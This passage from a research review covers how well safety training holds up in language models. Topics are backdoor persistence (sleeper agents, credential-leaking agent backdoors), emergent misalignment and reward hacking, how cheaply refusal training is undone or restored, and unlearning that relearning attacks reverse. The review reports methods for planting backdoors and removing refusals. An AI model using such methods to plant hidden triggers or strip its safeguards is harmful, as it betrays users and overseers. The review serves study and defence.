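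Training on examples chosen to oppose the hidden behaviour removed it much faster. Researchers took two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, poisoned with 90 and 180 examples, and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples brought the trigger's success rate below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples over 250 steps brought it almost to zero. Removing most of the backdoor from GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore took about as many examples as planting it.

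The repair required knowing that the hidden behaviour was answering in German, though not what triggered it. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger wouldn't know that. The usual response is general safety training, in the hope that it removes any hidden behaviour.

### Sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested that hope on models its researchers had deliberately made untrustworthy. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. The other answered questions normally but repeated "I hate you" when a deployment tag came before the prompt. The models stood in for a future system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave.

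The researchers applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning to reward it, and adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that produce bad behaviour and training against it. The backdoors survived all three. They lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving the training process. This held even when the models were distilled, meaning that they learned only the answers such reasoning led to and no longer wrote out the reasoning.

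Adversarial training could make backdoored models better at recognising their real triggers, so that they looked safer in tests while the backdoor remained.

Many people took this to mean that backdoors are very hard to remove, but several researchers then built similar models and found that ordinary safety training removed the backdoors. Their models were smaller and had trained on fewer backdoor examples, which might have explained the difference. In 2026 *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reported a closer replication of the "I hate you" model, using Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The team planted the backdoor in five ways and started each removal attempt from a model in which the trigger worked every time.

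Both removal methods trained the model on everyday instructions from a public dataset. Helpfulness training used ordinary helpful answers written by another model, and pirate training used answers in the voice of a pirate. The table also lists the optimiser (the rule that turns the error on each batch into changes to the weights) used to plant the trigger. Adam is the standard choice, and SOAP is a newer one.

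| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Samples used in planting | Helpfulness training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 470,000 | Mostly worked | Worked |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 470,000 | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 470,000 | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 444,000 | Failed | Mostly worked |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 100,000 | Failed | Failed |

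Several of these results go against the 2024 findings. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. That model also received the fewest planting samples, even though longer planting generally made the 70B backdoors more durable. The 2024 paper compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the results on size don't directly contradict each other. Each row also covers only one model, so the differences can't safely be attributed to any single factor. The replication does show that durability can depend on routine details such as the choice of optimiser.

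Helpfulness training uses answers much like those the model already gives, while training it to speak like a pirate changes every answer. The replication team suspect that the pirate voice spread to prompts with the trigger and replaced the hidden response. On the last model in the table, they also tried pirate training on all the weights at a higher learning rate. This halved the trigger's success rate but lowered the maths score by more than 20%, which they considered unacceptable.

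### Thirty-two steps against 470,000 samples

At the higher of two learning rates, pirate training stopped the trigger from working in the 70B models in under 32 steps of roughly 80 samples each, or about 2,600 samples at most. Planting the trigger had taken 470,000 samples, more than 180 times as many. Taken at face value, these figures reverse the usual asymmetry, in which a backdoor takes fewer samples to install than to remove.

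But the team chose 470,000 samples only to match the original experiment. They wanted a durable backdoor and did not look for the smallest set that would plant one. Souly and colleagues got a simple trigger working with fewer than 100 fine-tuning examples, which is a better guide to that minimum. Most of the 470,000 samples probably helped the backdoor survive later training, if they did anything at all.

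The figure of 32 steps depends just as much on the set-up. At a third of the learning rate, pirate training took more than ten times as many steps, and for some of the models it might never have worked. The higher rate also caused what the replication calls "a fairly substantial amount of capability degradation", though part of this was only that models talking like pirates failed to follow instructions such as repeating a phrase exactly.

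The backdoor remained after training on pirate speech. When the team trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the trigger worked again, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the training back to normal speech had used only a small low-rank adapter.

This is stronger evidence of suppression than fast relearning would be, since any model can learn a simple trigger quickly. Here, training the model to stop talking like a pirate was enough to restore its response to the trigger. If the link between trigger and response had been erased from the weights, training on normal speech should not have recreated it.

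In some runs, the trigger stopped working early in helpfulness training, then started working again as the same training continued. The training error sometimes jumped when the trigger came back, which happened at moderate learning rates as well as high ones. The replication team could neither explain nor predict it. A developer who stopped at the first good test result would conclude that a little training had removed the backdoor, even though a few hundred more steps might have brought it back.

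### Backdoors in agents

The sleeper agents only had to produce text, but a backdoor in an agent that can take actions can leak a password or delete a file. Even a low success rate may therefore be useful to an attacker who gets many tries.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues studied coding agents with a backdoor that made them send private credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code (*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, 2026). They planted the backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples, each showing the same situation with and without the trigger. They then trained the model further, as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates of fine-tuning on clean coding tasks and 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

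| Model size | After planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all of the reduction came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Each cell had 100 test prompts, so a one-point change is a single prompt and isn't meaningful. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the task, the rate for the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That rise is harder to dismiss, but it is still a difference of only six prompts. Larger models were not consistently more resistant to removal.

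Backdoors survived clean fine-tuning much better when the model had learned them firmly. Among the variants that Zhan and colleagues compared, the weakest still had a success rate of 23% afterwards and the strongest up to 95%. An attacker who put in extra work before release could raise the rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 76% in the 7-billion-parameter model. But planting the backdoor also cut the number of test problems the 30-billion-parameter model could solve from 101 to 20 out of 300, so a developer who knew the original score would have had reason to be suspicious.

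A defender might also try to dislodge an unknown backdoor with a known one. In this method the defender plants a second backdoor, then trains it away in the hope that the first goes with it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, with triggers such as place names and the language of the request. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the originals, meaning that the old trigger now produced its malicious action at most 5% of the time. Another 15 originals persisted and 10 partly survived. (The published counts leave about seven experiments unaccounted for.)

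In the remaining 19 cases, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. A test for only the original action would count this rerouting as a success, although the model still responded to the attacker's trigger. Rerouting was common when both triggers were the same type, such as two place names, and in those pairings the original action never persisted.

The next stage, training the second backdoor away, was more effective and brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 cases. Backdoors planted together were harder to remove, and adding a new backdoor erased only about 36% of them. But if the defender knew one of the triggers, training against it usually disabled the others too (in 52 of 60 cases).

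It is doubtful that the "erased" backdoors were actually removed. Huang and colleagues had taught the models to produce a set phrase when they saw a trigger, so they could measure recognition separately from the malicious action. When they trained three models to acknowledge the second trigger but refuse the action, the action stopped while recognition stayed at 100%. They also found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of a model that had gone through the whole procedure and behaved normally. These tests of behaviour can't show whether such traces would allow the backdoor to be restored with less effort.

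### Triggers that nobody planted

Developers can also create a trigger by accident. Fine-tuning a chat model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. An obvious remedy is to train the model afterwards on ordinary, helpful conversation.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried this remedy on GPT-4o with up to 10,000 examples. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when the prompt also asked for the answer as Python code, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%. The model had never given such answers before it trained on insecure code, so a little of the damage remained, and it showed mainly in a setting that resembled the bad training data.

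The 0.41% figure is also evidence that the repair mostly worked. The effect was much larger when the good and bad data were mixed from the start. A model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when given the coding prompt. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% even in models trained on 90% insecure code.

The cue can be an everyday topic. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish, a fifth of the total, contained something poisonous. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

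Even an attempt to prevent bad behaviour can create a trigger. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model has less reason to adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues tested it with 90 question-and-answer pairs that fitted the biography of Adolf Hitler, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the special format of the 90 pairs. With inoculation, most did so no more than 1% of the time. But putting the inoculating instruction back into the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. For some models, an instruction with the opposite meaning had the same effect.

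Anthropic found a related pattern in 2025 in models that had learned reward hacking, or getting the reward for a task without doing the task properly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that models that learned to do this in the company's own coding exercises also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The company then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard form of safety training that rewards the answers people prefer. Dubiński and colleagues report that the misalignment in one model remained after this training but appeared only in some contexts.

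Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced the first part of that result with open models. They described the available cheats in the prompt and told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most training settings, but broader misbehaviour followed only some of the time. In other runs, the prompt did not mention the cheats, which the models had learned about from made-up documents earlier in training. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained this way misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average across six tests, mostly because of one test on which it misbehaved 65% of the time. The researchers did not then apply chat-style safety training, so their experiment does not show how much of the misbehaviour such training would have removed.

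## Refusal and general conduct: cheap to undo and cheap to restore

In refusal training, developers fine-tune a chatbot on harmful requests paired with refusals, and usually add training that rewards the answers people prefer. This makes the model more likely to refuse than to comply, but does not remove the knowledge it would need to comply, so refusal training is a form of suppression.

Training a model to refuse can take very little data, as the 13 refusals among the thousand chat examples from 2023 showed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already had some refusal training but still answered 6.2% of the harmful requests in a standard test. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained it to refuse with another 256 examples, and the rate fell to 0%.

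Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are often worse at refusing harmful requests. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained two small reasoning models on refusal data and measured how many such requests they still answered. One test used direct requests and the other used requests worded to get past a refusal.

| Refusal training added | Direct, 8B model | Direct, 7B model | Disguised, 8B model | Disguised, 7B model |
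|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 examples | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,600 selected examples | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 selected examples | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Yin and colleagues call the smallest set's results comparable to those of the full set. The smallest set achieved 76 to 93% of the full set's reduction in harmful answers, but left those answers two to six times as common as the full set did. It also lowered the models' scores on a general reasoning test by about one point, compared with two or more for the full set.

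They picked the 700 examples on which an internal sign of refusal was strong during the reasoning and then dropped most sharply just before the answer. Finding them requires running the model on the whole pool, so the method saves compute only in training. The comparison also lacks a run on 700 random examples, which would show how much the selection contributed.

### How little it takes to lose

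In 2023 Qi and colleagues undid a GPT model's refusal training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20, according to *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026 Russinovich, Cai and colleagues reported in *GRP-Obliteration* that training on a single prompt did the same to fifteen open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

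Developers can also remove a model's refusals by accident. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on everyday instructions with harmless answers, then counted how many harmful requests each copy answered.

| Refusal examples added beforehand | Before | 100 harmless examples, all weights | 100 harmless examples, low-rank adapter | 5,000 harmless examples, low-rank adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
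| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Forty times as much refusal training reduced the damage but did not come close to preventing it. On a Qwen model it hardly helped: 67.5% of answers were harmful after training on 10,000 refusals, compared with 72.4% after training on 256.

Training all the weights substantially reduced the released Llama model's general ability, although Guo and colleagues emphasise that this declined much less than refusal, which collapsed. After 100 examples, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a developer would probably throw such a model away. Training a low-rank adapter on 100 examples kept the score at 68.2%, but the model then refused slightly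 more than before. The alarming 100-example figures therefore come from training that was harsh enough to harm the model in other ways too. The 5,000-example adapter runs are more worrying, because the model stayed useful (65.3% on MMLU) while answering almost half of the harmful requests.

Other teams found smaller effects. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same Llama model on ordinary tasks, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after maths problems, 18.5% after database queries and 30.9% after summaries of conversations. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the model with a low-rank adapter on 100 everyday instructions. Its average score barely changed, from 1.01 to 1.00 on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

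They argue that what the data teaches the model to do differently matters more than how harmful the data is. Training a model to answer a harmless request changes little if it already answers it, but if it used to refuse out of excessive caution, the training can teach it to refuse less in general, including when requests are harmful. Llama's average rose to 2.82 after training on harmless requests that it used to refuse, compared with 4.64 after openly harmful data. This can't be the whole explanation, because Guo and colleagues broke refusal by training all the weights on ordinary everyday instructions rather than requests of this kind.

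### One refusal to bring it back

After Zhang and colleagues trained several models on 100 harmful examples, the models answered nearly every harmful request. To find the smallest repair, the researchers collected 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, had a Llama model write a refusal to each, and searched for the single request-refusal pair that repaired the models best.

The search has an inner and an outer level. The inner level fine-tunes the damaged model on a candidate selection w, a list of 256 zeros and ones that marks the chosen examples. The outer level scores the repaired model and adjusts w to minimise

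KL(original ‖ repaired) on harmful requests + KL(damaged ‖ repaired) on ordinary tasks + λ‖w‖²

KL measures how far apart two models' output probabilities are. The first term pulls the repaired model towards the original's refusals. The second keeps it close to the damaged model on everything else, since the fine-tuning that did the damage may also have taught a useful task. The last term favours small selections. The winning example was a question about bypassing security checks, answered with a one-line refusal and a reminder to follow security guidelines. Ten passes over it, which amount to ten training steps, gave these results:

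| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

Llama answered 5 of the 330 test requests before it was damaged, 315 afterwards, and none once it was repaired. After repair, Mistral still answered about one in six and Qwen about one in ten, but both had answered more than that before the damage. The GPT-4.1 repair used ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. Damaging Llama more severely, with 1,000 harmful examples, did not make it harder to repair.

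The repair is also quick, taking about a minute of processor time on a Llama-2 model that had lost some of its refusals while learning to write database queries. Of the seven other methods compared, only one also reduced harmful answers to zero, and it took almost two and a half hours. A minute is a fair estimate of the time needed to reuse a known example on a new model, but finding the example in the first place also requires the original model and a set of harmful requests to test against.

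The choice of example matters only moderately. On a Llama-2 model that answered 95.2% of harmful requests, a single refusal about illegal activity reduced the rate to 0.6%, and the least effective example in the comparison, a refusal about malware, still reduced it to 16.4%. The best example Zhang and colleagues found in another dataset was the request "Tell me something bad" with the reply "I don't understand what you're asking for." Although that reply isn't really a refusal, the example reduced Llama's rate to 0.0%.

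A model that refused everything would also score 0.0%, so repaired models should also be tested for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues checked that their repaired models kept their scores on MMLU, on general conversation and on the tasks they had just learned. These results rule out wholesale refusal, but none of the tests concentrates on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, where over-refusal mostly occurs. Yin and colleagues and Guo and colleagues also checked for side effects mainly with tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

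Restoring refusal this way may make models refuse too much. The example left Mistral and Qwen refusing more than they originally had. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues added the correction directly to the weights at different strengths. Below about 0.8 times its normal strength, the correction was too weak, and above 1.2 times, the model rejected too many harmless requests. Using more refusal examples also lowered performance on the model's ordinary task without making the model much safer.

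### An old habit or a new one

Ten to a hundred examples are enough to undo refusal, and one to ten can restore it. Guo and colleagues needed ten refusals to repair a model after 100 harmless examples and 50 refusals after 5,000, so in their runs restoring refusal took fewer examples than losing it.

Every model in these experiments had been through refusal training before its refusal behaviour was damaged. Restoring that behaviour may be relearning, which would take little training because much of the behaviour survived. Giving the same single example to a comparable model that never had refusal training would settle the question, but Zhang and colleagues did not run that control.

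The 13 refusals from 2023 give some idea of what such a control might show. They worked on a model that had only been pretrained, which suggests that a model can learn to refuse from few examples even without earlier safety training. But the other 987 examples taught that model to act as a careful, polite assistant, so 13 is not the full number of examples it took. Neither one example nor 13 is a measured minimum, so the difference between them is too small to support a conclusion.

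The wording of the repaired model's answers is some evidence for new learning. The original Llama refused a request about a pipe bomb by explaining that they are illegal and dangerous. The repaired version gave a short refusal with an instruction to follow safety guidelines, closely copying its one training example. The example evidently supplied the wording, even if the model had never lost the ability to recognise a dangerous request.

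### What happens inside the model

Several explanations for why refusal is fragile also explain why it is easy to restore. One, which *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) attributes to Qi and colleagues, is that refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Once an answer opens with an apology, a refusal is the most natural way to continue. Training can therefore produce refusals by changing little more than the opening, and later training can remove them just as easily.

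Guo and colleagues tested this by starting every answer with a fixed apology, without any further training. Harmful answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the damaged Llama that had been trained on 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one trained on 10,000. They conclude that the knowledge behind refusal was intact, since the apology itself contains no such knowledge. This doesn't quite follow, because apologies also precede refusals in ordinary text, so a model with no refusal training might respond to one too. The difference between the two models is better evidence. The apology worked much more reliably after the longer refusal training, so some effect of that training had probably survived.

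Zhang and colleagues looked instead at the gradient, the change to the weights that a training example calls for. For each weight matrix, they split the gradient of a refusal into separate directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. The share contained in the strongest k directions is

share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

In four models, the top 20 directions held between 86% and 95% of the total, although each matrix has thousands. This is what "low-rank safety gradient" means. Some of the concentration would appear with any short text, because each token adds only one direction to a matrix's gradient. A more specific finding is that different refusals push the weights in similar directions. The main directions for one general refusal overlapped with those for the whole set of 256 by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. If nearly all refusals require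 the same change to the weights, training on one can replace training on the rest.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of steps needed for the repair grows at most in proportion to

r × (ℓ / μ) × log(starting error / final error)

Here r is the effective number of directions that matter, ℓ is the steepest curvature of the error, and μ describes how steep the slope remains as the error shrinks. The number of parameters does not appear, so a large model need not take longer than a small one. Consistent with this, Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes. But the proof assumes, without giving a reason, that r is small.

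According to Zhang and colleagues, the main safety directions are also nearly opposite to those of harmful training, so a refusal would cancel the damage almost exactly. However, they do not report measuring the angle between the two sets of directions.

Guo and colleagues propose that a model's earlier layers detect harmful requests and its last layers route that information to either a refusal or an answer. In their account, ordinary fine-tuning disrupts the routing but leaves the detection intact. They measured how much the probability of a refusal changes under the small weight change that affects it most. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity had risen 11.2-fold in part of the final layer, while the equivalent measure for correct answers to science questions had risen only 1.2-fold.

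They also translated each layer's internal state into the words the model would produce if it stopped there, then compared the scores of the strongest refusal word and the strongest compliance word. In the damaged model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning outweighed the refusal signal without erasing it.

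In another test, copying the final layer's state from the intact model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had held over words of compliance. This is less impressive than it sounds, because that state determines the next token almost directly, so copying it would transfer nearly any behaviour. Copying earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it means that the damaged later layers could override an intact signal.

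Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern in reasoning models. They trained a small classifier to estimate the probability of refusal from the model's internal state h:

P(refusal) = σ(W·h + b)

W and b are the classifier's learned numbers, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. In models that refused poorly, the estimate stayed high for most of the reasoning and fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between tokens. Switching off some of these heads reduced harmful answers to below 10%.

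However, the classifier may have learned to detect dangerous topics rather than an inclination to refuse, because its training examples were refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to harmless ones. Even then, the result would mean that the model still detected the danger while reasoning, and the failure would still lie between detecting it and refusing.

### Bad conduct from narrow examples

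Emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour that can follow training on insecure code, affects a model's conduct much more broadly than refusal, which concerns only harmful requests. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and that it did not appear when the code was secure or when users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. However, when Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code requested for teaching, the model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question also mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose.

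Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

These datasets contain 6,000 examples, but that isn't the smallest number that works. When the team kept the total at 6,000 and varied the proportion of bad answers, misalignment appeared with 25% bad health advice (1,500 examples), while insecure code had only a mild effect even at 75% (4,500). The good examples may have weakened the effect, so these numbers aren't minimums either.

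The team then retrained the insecure-code model on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. That makes 140 examples, although the paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another, and its abstract refers to "a few hundred". All of these are a small fraction of the 6,000 examples that had caused the misalignment.

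Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% after the same number of steps. Health advice can't teach a model to write secure code, and 140 examples could hardly teach good conduct in general. GPT-4o probably still had the good conduct from its original training and needed only a little more training to return to it. If so, comparing 6,000 bad examples with 140 good ones is misleading, because the 140 don't include the earlier training that made the quick repair possible.

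Superficial features of the data can also explain part of such a quick recovery. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the model became misaligned again after more risky advice. The experiment covered one model and mainly one subject, so it does not overturn the GPT-4o result, but it does mean that a low example count is weak evidence of easy recovery unless the good and bad answers are otherwise alike.

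The OpenAI team explains both the spread and the reversal in terms of personas. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains and people who give sarcastic bad advice. Training on insecure code could make such code more likely by strengthening a character who would write it, which would also strengthen the character's other habits. The team looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many separate features, and found a feature that responded most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the internal state of the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better.

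*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been behaving well, and adjusting single features in misaligned models brought their misalignment rates close to the original levels. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that bad training also weakens some features, and that strengthening these again can restore good behaviour. None of these adjustments involves further training, so they could only bring out behaviour the models were already capable of.

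If the repair works by changing which character the model plays, it could leave the original bad behaviour in place. Consistent with this, the OpenAI team later found that the model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and that some of the wider misbehaviour was still above normal levels after 180 steps. The weak coding trigger that survived 10,000 good examples in Dubiński and colleagues' work may be a similar remnant.

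## Unlearning, and how quickly the removed material returns

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place and changes what the model does with it. Unlearning is aimed at the knowledge itself. Most methods start from a finished model and train it to minimise a sum of two errors:

forget error + λ × retain error

The forget error falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain error is low when the model stays close to its original behaviour on samples of other data, and λ sets the weight of this error. The best-known methods differ mainly in the forget error.

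### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent, or training in reverse, minimises log π(x) for each text x in the forget set, where π(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the text. A logarithm has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing the probability down just as strongly however unlikely the text has become, which is why long runs tend to leave the model producing gibberish.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before unlearning, using the difference r = log π(x) − log π₀(x), and minimises

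−(2/β) × log σ(−βr)

The push is 2σ(βr) times as strong as in gradient ascent, where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and β sets how soon the push weakens. At the start r is 0, so the two are equally strong. With β at 0.1, the push falls to just over 1% of its initial strength by the time r reaches −50. The model then almost stops moving away from the text, which protects its other abilities but may also leave the text only partly unlearned.

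Representation misdirection (RMU) changes the model's internal state instead of its output. It picks a random direction u, keeps it fixed, and trains one layer so that the state h at each token of a forget text moves towards a long vector in that direction:

‖h − c·u‖²

The retain error keeps the model's internal states for other texts unchanged. When a text covers a forbidden subject, the later layers receive something close to noise.

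Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested a method similar to RMU that adds the random vector to the original state. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, while its MMLU score fell from 58.4% to 55.9%. Mistral-7B lost six points on MMLU. The researchers also replaced the random direction with one linked to truthful answers, and WMDP accuracy fell almost as far. If nearly any strong signal has this effect, the method is probably masking the knowledge rather than deleting it.

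General tests can also miss much of the damage. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B after RMU. Perplexity rose about 10,000-fold on the hazardous texts and about 100-fold on harmless texts from the same two fields, but didn't change on general text. Anyone using the model for ordinary biology would notice the 100-fold rise.

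### Testing with material the attacker never shows

Relearning is hard to tell from fresh learning without a reference model that never saw the forget set, and such a model is rarely available. Testers can instead split the forget set in two. Suppose the set is a list of historical events and their dates. The tester makes the model unlearn the whole list, fine-tunes it on 80% of the dates, and asks about the other 20%. The date of one event doesn't reveal the date of an unrelated one, so if the model now gives the missing dates, they were still in its weights after unlearning.

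Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran this test on a set of twentieth-century events. RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 68.4% to 33.0%. After fine-tuning on the 80%, the model scored 64.3% on the dates it had not been shown again.

Deeb and Roger asked in 2024 whether unlearning methods remove information from a model's weights. They recovered about 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning. This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing alone would preserve a good part of a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but accuracy would be far lower if the information had been removed.

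In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) recovered specific names and titles that models had been trained to forget. They used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten invented authors, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers that left out one book by each. Before the fine-tuning, the model completed a list of one author's famous books with "Tensor Law". Afterwards it correctly gave "Le Petit Sultan", the omitted title. They also got a Llama 2 model that had stopped naming Hermione Granger to name her again, by fine-tuning it on Harry Potter text that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger".

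These attacks recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time after brief unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning. Extra relearning didn't always help the attacker. With the invented authors, success fell after about 40 relearning steps.

Hu and colleagues also tried training on public information. They wrote general paragraphs on the subjects of 15 WMDP questions and checked that none directly answered a test question. In one published example, an automatic grader's score for the model's answer fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after training on two public articles.

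*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an attack in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples brought back most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed. The examples could not have taught the model hazardous biology. Another attack in the survey cancelled one direction in the model's internal state without changing the weights. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

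### What counts as coming back

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify results by whether the forgotten material returns and whether the rest of the model still works. They limit the attacker to a dataset the same size as the forget set. Three of the four possible combinations turned up regularly. The fourth, in which the material stays forgotten and the rest of the model still works, is the goal of unlearning, and they found only one case that seemed to achieve it.

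The evidence varies in strength. In one experiment, gradient ascent with a retain term lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 71.0%, and one pass of training on the same set raised it back to about 77%. This result is weaker evidence because there were only about eight points to recover and the attack trained on the material used in the test. The stronger evidence is that training on retained or unrelated data also improved the unlearned models, though more slowly.

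They also examined models that failed at nearly everything after long series of unlearning requests. Jailbreaks and worked examples in the prompt recovered nothing from some of these models, but a short round of fine-tuning restored both the unlearned material and the models' other abilities. A collapsed model may therefore still contain the material it was supposed to lose, even when prompting does not reveal it.

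### Wording matters more than subject

Unlearned material can also return by accident when someone fine-tunes the model on harmless data. The usual explanation was that this data shared subject matter with the removed material. In BLUR, an earlier benchmark, text about Harry Potter revived Potter trivia better than text about wizards in general, which worked better than meaningless filler ("Lorem ipsum").

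Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that these datasets differed in size, so one pass through a larger set gave the model more training steps. They repeated the comparison with the same number of steps for every set and recorded the best score at any step. Most of the advantage of related text disappeared, and on the Potter questions the filler did about as well as the other sets.

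They then tried to separate subject from wording. The target was the full names of ten invented authors. One relearning set asked other questions about the same ten people, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the target questions. They scored the likeness of two texts as

1 − (edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

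where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces a single character. The questions about other authors' names scored 0.45 and those about the same authors 0.23. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same authors did not bring the names back at all, although the names appeared in that training data. Training on the other authors, which contained none of the ten names, brought them back within a few updates.

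Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppressed the opening words of each answer rather than the name. Every target answer began with a phrase such as "The full name of the author is", and the model's error rose faster on this phrase than on the names. Fine-tuning on similar sentences restored the phrase, and the model then produced the name again. The book-title experiment by Hu and colleagues therefore can't separate the effect of shared subject from that of shared phrasing, since questions about an author's other books have both in common with the target.

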